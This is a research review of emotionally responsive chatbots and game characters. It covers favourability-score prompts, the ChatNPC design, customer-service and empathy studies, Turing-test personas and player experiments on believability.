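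The prompt gives the model a character profile and some rules. The character's favourability towards the player starts at 20. On every turn, the model returns a short reply and a whole-number change in favourability, with a suggested range of −5 to 15. The character agrees to become the player's partner once favourability reaches 100. The prompt requires the relationship to develop steadily only if the player is natural, sincere and tactful.

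The player needs 80 points and can gain at most 15 a turn, so it takes at least six perfect turns. At a more ordinary 5 points a turn, it takes 16. The best remark adds three times as many points as the worst one removes, so a player who alternates perfect compliments with insults gains 10 points every two turns and reaches 105 on the fifteenth turn, despite seven insults.

Flattery is the obvious way to exploit this. Hsu and colleagues print an exchange in which the player tells the character she is beautiful and asks whether she is popular, and she replies that the player is making her blush. They don't give the change in score, but a model that writes such a reply will probably add points, and nothing in the prompt makes repeated compliments worth less. The model has to judge sincerity from a line of text, and a player can easily fake it. The model could also return a number outside the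 range, such as 40, unless the game's code enforces the limits.

PARRY's old rule would help. If each perfect turn closed 15% of the remaining distance to 100, the first would add 12 points and the tenth fewer than 3. The total would never quite reach 100, so the designer would have to lower the threshold, perhaps to 90. Reaching that would take 13 perfect turns. Ordinary code could also make an insult lower the total by more than a compliment raises it, or ignore repeated praise on the same subject. The language model would then only have to judge each remark, and the designer would control how much each judgement changes the total.

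### ChatNPC

ChatNPC is a companion character that talks to players while they play. Adjeisah, Zhang and colleagues at Bournemouth University and Sony Interactive Entertainment published the design in November 2026. Their paper, *Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions*, describes four main parts that feed a language model.

The emotion encoder estimates how the player feels. It turns the spoken line into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares this with the lists for the 28 GoEmotions categories, and always picks the one closest category. The median line in the test data is only five words long, which is not much evidence for choosing among 28 categories. If the label is unclear, the prompt can also include a language model's 30-word summary of the player's emotions.

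The context check compares a description of the current situation in the game with the previous one and scores their similarity, with 1 being an exact match. If the score is above a threshold of about 0.8 to 0.9, the check treats the situation as unchanged. The system adjusts the instructions in the prompt based on the result, so that the companion doesn't keep discussing a battle after the player has left it.

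The memory keeps recent messages in the prompt and moves older ones to a database. The system searches this database by meaning, so it can check whether the player has already attempted a mission. The persona sets the character's personality, knowledge and way of speaking, and includes a sample line from the game to imitate. The model also writes a private "inner monologue" of up to 50 words before it replies. When Adjeisah and colleagues allowed longer outputs, the monologue tended to appear in the reply, so they lowered the limit.

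ChatNPC does not store an emotional state for its character. The emotion label describes the player, and the character's mood depends on what the model writes in response. The prompt requires the companion to be polite and helpful, and to calm players who are in difficulty. These instructions suit a friendly guide, but a smuggler would need something more, such as a favourability score or the chain-of-emotion method, in which the model works out what the character feels before replying.

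Adjeisah and colleagues trained the model on dialogue from a commercial studio's archives, with replies that a language model had written and people had partly checked and edited. The trained model scored 0.83 for similarity in meaning to approved replies, compared with 0.57 for the same model without this training. Switching off the context check lowered the results. They offer only sample conversations as evidence for the emotion encoder, so its effect on the quality of the replies is unknown.

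Eighteen people then tried ChatNPC and answered four questions. The first column after the question counts the most favourable of the five possible answers.

| Question | Very well | Quite well | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it respond appropriately to emotional cues? | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Is the dialogue coherent and meaningful? | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| Is the response human-like? | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Does it feel personal and relevant? | 5 | 11 | 2 |

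None of the raters gave a negative answer, but they didn't try a version without the emotion encoder, so we can't tell from the ratings whether reading the player's emotions helped. The raters may also have helped create the style they were rating. Eighteen people had checked and edited replies for the training data, and the paper refers to the same demographic profile for them and for the raters. Adjeisah and colleagues describe the study as an initial pilot.

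Replies took 5 to 8 seconds with the encoder and 14 to 20 seconds when a language model summarised the player's emotion instead. Both versions' replies were about equally close to the approved ones. Adjeisah and colleagues acknowledge that even the faster version is too slow for live play. For example, a player who shouts "We need support" in a gunfight may be killed before the companion answers.

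### Released games

Game characters that use language models often respond slowly. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 academic papers on such characters and found response times from 2.6 to 15 seconds for conversation-sized tasks. Twenty of the 42 systems had some model of emotion or personality, but only 13 had the long-term memory a character needs to hold a grudge from one session to the next. Cost is also an obstacle, since a game with a million daily players who each have 50 exchanges would need 50 million model calls a day. Studios also need to check dialogue before release, which is difficult when a model may write a different line each time.

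One of the reviewed systems avoids most of these problems by using the language model before the game goes on sale. The model writes each line in several emotional tones, and during play a small program learns from the player's reactions which tone to choose. The choice takes less than a second, and writers can read every line in advance. This is close to the method of *Façade*, except that a machine does much of the writing, and in both the character can only discuss what was prepared in advance.

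Some players can already talk freely to game characters. Mian and colleagues mention *Vaudeville*, a mystery game, and Mantella, an unofficial add-on that brings language-model conversations to *Skyrim*. In May 2025 Epic Games added a Darth Vader to *Fortnite* who answered players' speech using a language model. *Where Winds Meet*, a Chinese role-playing game released worldwide in November 2025, lets players type to some of its characters and befriend them through conversation.

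It is harder to tell which of these games are designed to adapt to the player's tone. A language model receives the player's words, so it will usually answer abuse and politeness differently even if the developer has done nothing about sentiment. A stronger form of adaptation would store the effect of the player's tone, so that rudeness on Monday changes the character's behaviour on Friday. The friendships in *Where Winds Meet* come closest to this, though they can also grow because the player keeps talking, whatever the tone.

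## Do people find emotionally responsive chatbots more human?

Researchers have seldom asked users directly whether responding to sentiment makes a chatbot seem more human. More often they have asked whether people trust the chatbot, feel better after talking to it or find it empathic. Others have run Turing tests on systems in which emotional manner was one feature among many. The results look contradictory at first, partly because some chatbots were much newer than others and partly because some users had real problems while others only imagined having them. The results also depend a good deal on whether people knew they were talking to a machine.

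### A help desk that adjusts its tone

Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, built two versions of an IT help desk chatbot on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. In the responsive version, the word-list program VADER scored the sentiment of each message, and the score determined which of three instructions the chatbot received. Each instruction named an emotion and a suitable tone for the reply. The other version was always instructed to stay stoic and concentrate on the problem.

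Thirty friends and relatives of the researchers took part. Each received a made-up technical problem, such as Word crashing whenever it opens, and a made-up mood, such as wanting to be home after a rough day at work. Fourteen talked to the responsive bot and 16 to the stoic one. They then rated five statements from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Responsive bot | Stoic bot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can handle complex queries | 4.29 | 3.50 | 0.043 |
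| It has the knowledge to answer my questions | 4.36 | 3.44 | 0.010 |
| I trust it to assist me | 4.14 | 3.13 | 0.007 |
| I would use it again | 4.36 | 3.31 | 0.011 |
| It was supportive and understanding | 4.21 | 3.31 | 0.053 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two bots were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Brun and colleagues count "supportive and understanding" among the significant differences, but its p-value in their table is slightly above 0.05. The gap on that statement is bigger than the one for complex queries, but its p-value is higher because people disagreed more about how supportive the stoic bot was.

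A common way to express the size of such a gap is

d = difference between the two averages / standard deviation

The effect on trust is large (d ≈ 1.07), but with only 30 people, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.8.

The responsive bot was not significantly better than the other bot at solving people's problems or reducing their negative mood. Two-thirds of all participants said the bot had solved their problem, and negative mood fell from 2.49 to 1.90 on a scale from 1 to 5 during the conversations. People therefore credited the responsive bot with more knowledge because of how it talked, which raises the question of whether they trusted it too much.

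Brun and colleagues measured trust and competence but did not ask whether either bot seemed human. The nearest evidence is a handful of comments from the responsive group, such as "felt like conversation" and "had a great personality". The comparison bot was deliberately flat. A third bot that was equally friendly whatever people typed would have shown whether they liked the responsive bot's adjustments or just its warmth.

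### Cheerfulness from a machine

*Bots with feelings* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2023) tested chatbots that were friendly regardless of the user's sentiment. In the three experiments, described in Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022), the cheerful agents used words such as "delighted" and "happy" and more exclamation marks, while the neutral agents did not.

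In the first experiment, 155 people sought help with an item missing from an order. Cheerful wording improved opinions of the service among those who believed they were talking to a person, but made no difference among those who knew it was a bot. In the second experiment, 88 people imagined using a bot to return a textbook. Those who wanted a sociable relationship with the agent tended to like the cheerful version, but those who wanted only a transaction had a worse experience with it.

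Han and colleagues looked for the reason in a third experiment, with 177 students. They propose two opposing processes. One is emotional contagion, in which the customer catches some of the agent's good mood. The other is a clash with expectations, because customers expect feelings from a human assistant but not from a machine, and may react badly when a machine displays them.

These results conflict less with those of Brun and colleagues than they first appear to. A bot that is "delighted" to hear about a missing parcel uses a tone that doesn't fit the customer's situation, whereas the help-desk bot adjusted its tone to each message. The expectation may also have weakened since the experiments, which took place before most people had talked to a fluent language model.

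Advertising a chatbot's emotions can create a different gap between expectation and experience. *Enhancing EmoBot* (2025) describes a test of a chatbot that works out its emotions by appraisal, as some game characters do. Sixteen people in Bangladesh read an explanation of what EmoBot could do, rated what they expected from 0 to 10, talked to it, and rated it again. Few studies have asked people directly about human-like quality. In this one, they expected 8.7 for it and gave EmoBot 5.4 after the conversation.

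EmoBot's emotions were fairly accurate (6.8, against an expected 8.9), but its replies often had little to do with what people had said (4.1, against an expected 8.3). One participant said that proper emotion alone wouldn't be enough, and that the bot would have to be as good as ChatGPT. The study had no emotionless EmoBot for comparison, so we can't tell whether the emotion helped a little, but it clearly didn't make up for irrelevant answers.

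### Angry customers and unease

Companies often give customer-service bots a name and a face to make them seem more human. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues found that this can backfire with angry customers. They first analysed 461,689 chats from 2016 and 2017 between a mobile phone company's customers and its bot, which had a woman's name, a cartoon portrait and a page listing its likes and dislikes. They counted angry words and took a customer's use of the bot's name as a sign of treating it like a person.

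Customers rated only about 7.5% of the chats. In those, using the name was associated with lower satisfaction when the customer's messages contained anger, and was unrelated to satisfaction otherwise. An angry customer may use a name to scold, so this finding needed support from an experiment.

In the experiment, 197 people read a story about a new camera that arrived broken, either in a plain version or with maddening delays added. They then went through a simple scripted chat. Half chatted with "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and used the pronoun "I", and the others with "the Automated Customer Service Center". A separate experiment used the same design with a sad story. The table shows satisfaction out of five stars.

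| Customer's state | Automated Customer Service Center | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Sad | 1.90 | 2.53 |

The differences are significant for angry and sad customers but not for neutral ones. Crolic and colleagues also explain this result by expectations. A name and a face lead customers to expect a more capable agent, and angry people are quicker to blame and punish one that disappoints them. In further experiments that support this account, the penalty disappeared either when the bot solved the problem or when the researchers lowered people's expectations beforehand. A bot more capable than the scripted ones of that period might therefore avoid much of the penalty.

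Crolic and colleagues varied the bot's appearance, not the emotion in its replies, so they did not test whether a heartfelt apology raises expectations in the same way. Their results show that the same humanlike features can annoy angry customers and please sad ones, a difference that a plain sentiment score would not capture.

A machine that seems to have feelings can cause unease as well as disappointment. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that robots that look almost human make people uncomfortable, an effect known as the uncanny valley. One explanation is that such a robot's behaviour falls short of its appearance. Another is that people find the idea of a feeling machine disturbing in itself. In 2012 the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner reported that a computer unnerved people more when they read that it could feel than when they read that it could plan. The customer-service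 experiments measured satisfaction and trust, so they don't show whether an ordinary "I'm sorry" from a bot is enough to cause unease.

### What persuades judges in Turing tests

Judges in a Turing test don't know which partner is the machine, so the expectation that machines have no feelings can't count against a particular reply in the same way. Their verdicts depend heavily on manner. When Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang, judges picked it over a real person 73% of the time. When the researchers told it only to convince the judge that it was human, the figure fell to 36%. Without the persona, the figure for Meta's LLaMa-3.1 fell from 56% to 38%.

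Language style was the most common reason judges gave for a verdict (27%), followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Judges asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in half of the 1,023 games, but questions about human experiences were among the least effective strategies. Judges did better when they typed something bizarre to see what would happen. Emotional tone could also mislead them. One judge found the human partner hostile and was 87% confident that the 1960s program ELIZA was the person instead, on the grounds that "a real human wouldn't be this hostile".

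*Identity from the Outside* summarises an earlier randomised test with GPT-4, which also found that the persona made the decisive difference. In short text chats with strangers, judges took GPT-4 for human in 54% of conversations, ELIZA in 22% and real people in only 67%. *Who are you?* (2026) reports a much larger game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a language model playing a persona. Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when it was a bot.

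Chatbots are easier to tell from humans when they speak. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded short spoken conversations between volunteers and nine voice systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often with the system playing a role such as a friend back from a holiday. In an online game, 397 people listened to the recordings and guessed whether the second speaker was human. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, but the voice systems only 7% to 31% of the time.

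Li and colleagues had people score the conversations on 18 features to find out which ones revealed that a speaker was a machine. The systems came close to humans on logic and remembering what the other speaker had said. They fell short on emotional expression, the character they projected, and the sound of their speech, which had a regular rhythm, badly placed stress and a lack of "um"s or breaths. This is the most direct evidence that emotional expression matters for human-likeness, although it comes from 2025 systems and listeners who could not ask questions.

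Listeners who knew AI well were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least, which suggests the test gets harder for machines as people gain experience. In text, however, Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often.

Software can also detect differences that people overlook. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models reply to social media posts in the style of particular users, then trained a classifier to tell these replies from the real ones. It was right at least 85% of the time at first, and 70–80% of the time after the researchers tried to make the models more convincing. Emotional tone remained one of the more reliable clues, as the real and generated replies differed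 in how much affection, optimism and other positive emotion they expressed.

Models given extra training to follow instructions were easier to detect than the raw versions. That training generally makes a model more helpful and polite, which may make its emotional tone less like that of people arguing online. Most of the models were small, and the best current ones may be harder to detect.

None of these tests varied emotional responsiveness on its own, because a persona changes spelling, sentence length and attitude all at once. But the persona that fooled the most judges was reserved and used slang, rather than being warm and attentive like a support bot. A chatbot that acknowledges every feeling may be pleasant to use and still seem like a machine to a suspicious judge.

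### Empathic words and the AI label

People often rate language models' written replies as more empathetic than those by human writers. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a study in which medical professionals compared AI's and doctors' answers to patients' questions without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI's answers in 78.6% of 585 cases and found them more empathetic. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, outside raters also judged AI replies more compassionate, even when the human writers were trained crisis responders.

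People rate replies lower when they believe the replies came from AI. In *AI can help people feel heard*, a study by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, people described a complicated situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or an AI, labelled, sometimes falsely, as human or AI. AI replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, but the AI label made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt about equally heard by either source.

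In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as more empathic when it was labeled "human" than when it was labeled "AI" (d = 0.27). With an effect of this modest size, the typical person in the "human" group gives a higher rating than about 61% of the "AI" group. Advice labeled as the joint work of a human and an AI was rated less empathic than "human" advice by about as much (d = 0.26). The labels did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

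*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,282 people. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers labelled them as coming from either a human or AI. People found the replies less empathic when they were labelled as AI, and also when they suspected that a human had used AI to help write them. According to the journal version, the AI label lowered ratings mainly for replies that emphasised sharing the person's emotion and caring about them. People seem to discount "I feel for you" from a sender they believe can't feel, which fits the expectation mechanism Han and colleagues proposed for cheerful bots.

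In three of their experiments, Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine a series of events, many of them painful, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. For each event, participants chose whether to get a reply from a human or an AI by picking a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". They then read a reply that actually came from that source and rated it on a seven-point scale.

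| Participants | Writers of the human replies | Chose the human deck | AI's lead in the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults online | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 points |
| 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 points |
| 195 students | Crisis responders and other writers chosen for quality | 62.1% | 0.18 points |

People tended to prefer human empathy, but they then rated the AI's replies higher and thought more effort had gone into them, even though they knew which replies were the AI's. Most of the AI's lead disappeared when the human writers were good at the task (last row of the table). A claim that AI is "more empathic than people" may therefore reflect only that it writes better condolences than a student who has to write 40 of them.

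Feeling heard by a reply is also different from finding it human. People can rate an AI reply as highly empathetic because it is longer, more patient and more thorough than most people's replies, but those same qualities might lead judges in a Turing test to identify it as a machine.

### Real problems over several weeks

Most of the experiments so far gave people an imagined problem and a single exchange. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected 695 conversations in which 109 employees of a large technology company used a chatbot for their own affairs over about four weeks, such as writing tasks, trouble with a manager and conflicts with friends. After each conversation, the employees rated every reply on seven dimensions of empathy, including whether the chatbot understood their feelings, understood their goals and remembered what they had said.

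Suh and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four chatbots without revealing which. The chatbots ran on GPT-4, GPT-4 with added instructions to be empathic, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. After adjustment for differences between people and topics, users rated the chatbot with the added instructions 0.35 points higher for empathy, on a five-point scale, than plain GPT-4. Its lead over the other two was slightly larger.

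Getting at least one bad reply mattered more than the added instructions. Conversations in which the user rated at least one reply "poor" on some dimension scored 0.66 points lower overall, and the raw gap was large (d = 1.14). Part of this link is bound to be circular, because the same person gave both ratings and a conversation that is going badly will produce both poor replies and a poor overall score. Still, the users' comments make the connection believable.

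When a user worried about several projects told the chatbot that its seven productivity tips were overwhelming, it apologised and sent three more, and the user called its empathy "superficial". Another user was pleased that the chatbot remembered a detail about the shorter walks they had been taking with their dog. One participant said that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful", and when participants ranked the seven dimensions, they most often put understanding the user's goals and perspective first, ahead of recognising feelings.

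This matches the experience with EmoBot. It also limits what the help-desk study can show, because the participants' Word crash was invented and they lost nothing if the friendly answer was wrong. In SENSE-7, 42 of the 151 people who submitted at least one conversation did not complete the study, and those who stayed may have been more satisfied, which would bias the results.

The effect of a responsive tone can last through repeated use, at least over a few days. *Towards Understanding Emotional Intelligence for Behavior Change Chatbots* (Ghandeharioun, McDuff and colleagues, 2019) reports a one-week trial in which a phone app asked 39 people about their mood five times a day. Users marked their mood on a grid, so the system did not have to estimate it. One group got replies that fit their mood and included emojis, such as "Oh I see. I'm sorry to hear that." The other group always got neutral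 replies, such as "Thanks for the rating."

In the responsive group, 80.6% of mood reports were positive, compared with 69.1% in the neutral group. The responses may have cheered people up, or people may have found it nicer to report good news to a bot that celebrated it. A standard mood questionnaire at the start and end of the week showed no significant difference between the groups. Within the responsive group, the more extraverted half liked the bot better (5.17 out of 7, against 4.43), so studies may disagree partly because their participants differed.

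### How much emotion people want

If a responsive tone helps some people and irritates others, the strength of the emotion could matter as much as its presence. Huang, Xu and Hong (2026), in *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, showed 51 people twelve situations, including a promotion, a breakup and a death in the family. Each came with an unemotional, a moderately emotional and a deeply emotional chatbot reply, all prewritten and similar in length and amount of advice. The researchers reminded participants at the start that any emotion in the replies came from an algorithm.

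| Style of reply | Average satisfaction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Unemotional | 4.96 | 2.41 |
| Moderately emotional | 7.98 | 1.32 |
| Deeply emotional | 7.96 | 2.18 |

People rated both emotional styles much higher than the unemotional one, even though they all knew the feeling was simulated. The two emotional styles had almost the same average rating, but ratings of the deeply emotional replies varied far more. A designer who has to pick a single setting would be safer with the moderate one.

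Preferences also changed with the situation. People leaned towards deep emotion for a promotion or a dream job, and towards moderate emotion for regret over past mistakes. After a breakup, relatively many wanted a moderate or unemotional reply. The overall effect of the situation was significant, but no two situations differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants were also choosing between finished replies to someone else's story, which is easier than reading a reply to their own bad news.

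Huang and colleagues' participants, whose average age was 27, already used chatbots often. Before the task, 38 of the 51 agreed that they could form an emotional connection with a chatbot, and 44 did afterwards. The customers in Han and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, did not expect a machine to show emotion. If more people come to believe they can connect emotionally with chatbots, the penalty for a cheerful bot may shrink.

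Some people were still uneasy, however. Over the session, 14 people moved towards wanting deeper emotion, but nine who had first preferred deep emotion switched to moderate, often because the most emotional replies seemed exaggerated or artificial.

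## Do players find emotionally responsive characters more believable?

Customers may resent sympathy from a bot, but players have less reason to object to a character's feelings, because they agree to treat a game's innkeeper as a real innkeeper while they play. Behaviour that doesn't fit him, such as cheerfully offering ale while his kitchen burns, spoils this.

Researchers have seldom built two versions of one game that differ only in whether the characters respond to the player's feelings. Of the 42 studies of language-model characters that Mian and colleagues reviewed, 16 had no comparison, and only 7 included scripted or static characters. The player studies typically had 25 to 30 participants, often students in one place. The newer ChatNPC pilot by Adjeisah and colleagues also had no second version for comparison.

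### Time spent talking

*Spoken conversational AI in video games* (Fraser, Papaioannou and Lemon, 2018) is one of the few direct comparisons, and one of the oldest. The researchers adapted a conversation system from Amazon's Alexa Challenge so that players could speak freely to a character in a role-playing game. They made two prototypes, one in which the software analysed the player's sentiment and the character had a model of emotion, and one in which the character neither detected nor reacted to emotions. They measured engagement by how long players spent talking to the character, and the paper's subtitle gives the result, that "emotional dialogue management increases user engagement".

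Players could speak freely in both versions, so the gain can't come from replacing a menu with open conversation. But the emotional version both detected the player's mood and gave the character a mood. Players may have enjoyed a character with moods whether or not those moods were related to their own.

Longer conversations are also weak evidence of believability. Suppose a player asks a guard for directions. A flat guard gives them, and the player leaves after 40 seconds. An emotionally responsive guard takes offence at the player's tone, and the player spends 90 seconds calming him down. The player may have found the guard lifelike, or may have been struggling with software that mistook a joke for an insult. A guard who turned his back after the first insult might be the most believable of all, even though his conversations would be the shortest.

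### Working out the feeling before the line

Croissant and colleagues (2024), in *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents*, asked players how natural a character seemed. Normally, a language model writes the character's reply directly from the player's message. In a chain of emotion, the software first prompts the model to appraise the situation and describe how the character would feel about it. It stores that description, then prompts the model for a reply that takes the feeling into account. Later feelings can build on the stored ones.

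The method does informally what the game program GAMYGDALA does with numbers. The model infers from the text what the character stands to lose, so the designer doesn't have to list the character's goals and give each one a value. However, the method adds a step before every line, which makes the player wait longer.

The researchers first tested whether appraising a described situation helped GPT-3.5, the model they used, name the fitting emotion. It did better when it appraised the situation first than when it answered directly or could refer to its previous answers.

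They then fed identical lines from a break-up conversation to three versions of a character. One had no memory of the conversation, one had the conversation so far in its prompt, and one had both the conversation and the chain of emotion. When the character with memory alone heard the news, it said it was "shocked and hurt". The chain-of-emotion character said, "I… I never expected this". It also expressed mixed feelings earlier, where the others expressed plain pain and sadness. A word-counting program gave its sentences an average authenticity score of 82.6, against 61.9 for memory alone. The scores were similar when real players typed their own lines (72.0 against 74.0), so the earlier difference may have depended on the prepared script.

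In the main experiment, 30 people played all three versions of a short game, in varying order. The player meets a long-term partner, Chibitea, at a café and has to break up with her, while her goal is to stay together. After eight exchanges, the player answered twelve questions about the character, five of which are in the table.

| Statement or question | No memory | Memory | Memory and chain of emotion | p |
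|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's reactions were natural | 4.43 | 4.89 | 5.71 | 0.03 |
| The agent reacted to my input | 5.43 | 6.29 | 6.54 | 0.04 |
| The agent is sensitive to others' feelings | 5.14 | 5.39 | 6.25 | 0.04 |
| The agent's behaviour was human-like | 4.82 | 5.36 | 5.75 | 0.15 |
| How warm was the agent? | 6.07 | 6.38 | 5.55 | 0.09 |

The published paper gives the scale as 0 to 6, but several averages are above 6, so the real maximum was probably 7. This doesn't affect the comparison between versions, but it makes a score of 5.71 harder to interpret.

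The fairest comparison is between the chain of emotion and memory alone, because a character that forgets each line after answering it is bound to seem odd. The chain of emotion scored 0.82 points higher on naturalness, a medium-sized gap (d ≈ 0.53) at the edge of significance (p = 0.05). It scored 0.39 points higher on human-likeness (d ≈ 0.21), where the three versions did not differ significantly. An experiment with a separate group for each version would need roughly 350 players per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small. It is therefore unclear whether the method makes a character seem more human.

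There is also reason to be cautious about the positive results. Three of the twelve questions gave p-values below 0.05, more than the average of 0.6 expected by chance if the versions were equally good. But all three were close to the threshold, and none was near the p-value of about 0.004 required by the strictest common correction for asking twelve questions.

On the other hand, the reported test statistics suggest that the analysis treated each player's three sets of ratings as if they came from three different people. That ignores that some players rate everything highly, and it usually makes real differences harder to find. A larger study with a better-suited analysis could strengthen the result or remove it.

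The character that players found most natural had the lowest average rating for warmth, though the differences in warmth were not significant. In the players' own conversations, its language was also less positive than that of the other two versions, and this difference was significant. Less positive language suits the character, a woman whose partner is leaving her. If the pattern is real, the chain of emotion helped by making the character less pleasant at the right moment.

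The game was short, and everything the player said concerned the break-up, so the whole history fitted in the prompt. In a role-playing game that lasts for weeks, the software would have to decide which of hundreds of stored feelings matter when the player walks in. Croissant and colleagues expected the method's benefit to change with newer models. A current model may produce mixed feelings without the extra step.

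### The player's own emotions

A character's emotions can also change how the player feels. Marincioni and colleagues (2024) studied how a language-model character's emotional state affects the player's emotions, in an experiment included in the review by Mian and colleagues. Marincioni's team published their code but used a closed commercial platform, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly.

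Even a strong effect on players' emotions would not show that they find a character believable. A badly written character can make a player angry, and a tune can make a listener sad without portraying a character.

*AI-based Affective Mirroring in Video Game NPCs* (Šinković, 2024), a student thesis at the University of Twente, describes a dating game designed to make players attached to its characters. Software detects the player's emotion from their facial expression, and the characters mirror it. Players may find this flattering, but a character who smiles whenever the player smiles shows no opinion of her own. The design could therefore make players more attached to a character while making her less believable, so a researcher would have to measure both.

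Research on politeness gives more direct evidence about realism, although politeness is more about manners than feeling. In *Dialogs with GenAI NPCs*, Zargham, Tonini and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier speech-based game in which they built politeness into players' interactions with characters. Players became more mentally engaged and found the game more realistic. They also adjusted their speech to a character's gender and rank, as people do at work. The game recognised only a fixed dictionary of voice commands, so a player's manner may matter even when characters understand little language, provided that it affects what happens in the game.

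### Free conversation compared with scripts

More recent experiments have mostly compared free conversation with prewritten menus. Hsu and colleagues tested 130 people aged 18 to 30 on their festival game, *Campus Culture Week*. They randomly gave half the players a version with language-model characters and free typing, and the other half a version with scripted characters and preset options. Everyone did the same seven activities in the same order, from small talk to making a poster, and then rated the whole game. Higher scores for effort and uncertainty are worse.

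| Measure | Scripted characters | Language-model characters | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 5.07 | 5.74 | < 0.001 |
| Effort of expressing oneself | 3.60 | 4.75 | < 0.001 |
| Uncertainty about responses | 3.46 | 4.17 | 0.003 |
| Usability | 6.10 | 5.41 | < 0.001 |
| Trust | 5.85 | 5.47 | 0.020 |
| Social presence | 5.40 | 5.48 | 0.639 |
| Overall experience | 5.82 | 5.65 | 0.195 |

Players felt freer with the language-model characters, but they had to work harder and trusted the system less, and the overall experience was no better. Social presence, the sense of being with someone, is the measure closest to realism. It was practically the same in both versions, though players might be expected to feel it much more strongly when they type their own words and the character composes its own answers.

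To see how the gains and losses might cancel out, Hsu and colleagues used a mediation analysis. It estimates how far the version of the game changes an intermediate factor, such as trust (a), and how far that factor goes with a better experience (b):

indirect effect = a × b

With language-model characters, greater autonomy was associated with a 0.16-point gain in overall experience, while lower trust and usability were associated with losses of 0.19 and 0.40 points. These associations come from answers the same players gave in one questionnaire, so they don't prove that low trust caused a worse experience. Still, they suggest that a studio would gain more by making free conversation easier to use than by adding more freedom.

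In the relationship-building activity, which had a favourability score, players found the language-model version more mentally demanding (4.16 against 3.25) and no more enjoyable (5.66 against 5.76, p = 0.52). But 16 of the 65 players with language-model characters chose this activity as best suited to free typing, and eight of them said typing helped emotional resonance.

None of this shows whether emotional responses help, because the two versions differed in how players entered their lines and in how the game produced its answers. Scripted characters can respond to tone too. A test of emotional responses would let both groups type freely to language-model characters. In one group, favourability would rise and fall with the player's remarks. In the other, it would rise by a fixed amount each turn, whether the player was kind or rude.

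*Quest of Aivengarde* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of free conversation. In this role-playing game, 64 participants tried one design with fixed dialogue and three that used a language model to rephrase the written lines, mix written and generated lines, or generate everything. The fully generated design led to longer and more natural conversations, and was especially engaging for casual players. A pilot paper on the game, *Open-Ended NPC Dialogue Favors Casual Players* (2025), also had 64 participants and reported similar results. The two papers may share participants, so they may not be independent evidence.

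The experiments disagree about who benefits. In *Campus Culture Week*, neither how often people played games nor which kinds they preferred was reliably linked to their experience of the language-model characters. The difference may come from the games, or from how each team defined a casual player. There is more agreement that letting players speak freely has drawbacks. Zargham and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment by Christiansen and colleagues, in which players of a mystery game either spoke freely to language-model characters or used dialogue trees. Speaking freely made the game more immersive, but it also confused some players, who had no structure to guide their questions.

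### Consistency and surprise

A character that responds to feelings changes from moment to moment, and each change can make it seem inconsistent. Poivet, Pelachaud and Auvray (2025), in *Breaking players' expectations*, tested how inconsistency affects believability in a military shooting game from the publisher Ubisoft. They made four silent videos in which the main character approaches a soldier or a civilian, who either attacks or surrenders. The character is coherent when its behaviour fits its looks, as when a soldier attacks or a civilian surrenders, and incoherent when a soldier kneels or a civilian opens fire.

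In an online experiment, 102 players watched all four videos and rated the incoherent characters as less intelligent, harder to understand and less aware of their surroundings. Coherence explained about 22% of the variation in ratings of whether the behaviour made sense and 24% of the variation in ratings of predictability, both large effects.

In a further experiment at Ubisoft's Paris office, people first played two missions, each with ten characters. For one group, every soldier attacked and every civilian surrendered. For a second group, the roles were always reversed. For a third, both soldiers and civilians could attack or surrender. The second group shot at enemies from closer range than the first, which suggests that they hesitated, but they learned the new rule. At the end, players in the third group were the least sure whether to shoot a civilian.

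After the missions, players rated the same four videos. They again found the incoherent characters less predictable and less sensible, but this time gave them slightly higher scores for personality. Coherence explained about 1% of the variation in personality ratings, compared with 34% for predictability. Even this small effect suggests that believability is difficult to measure. The questionnaire treats both predictability and personality as parts of believability, and surprising behavior can lower one and raise the other, so a single average could hide the difference between a dull character and an erratic one.

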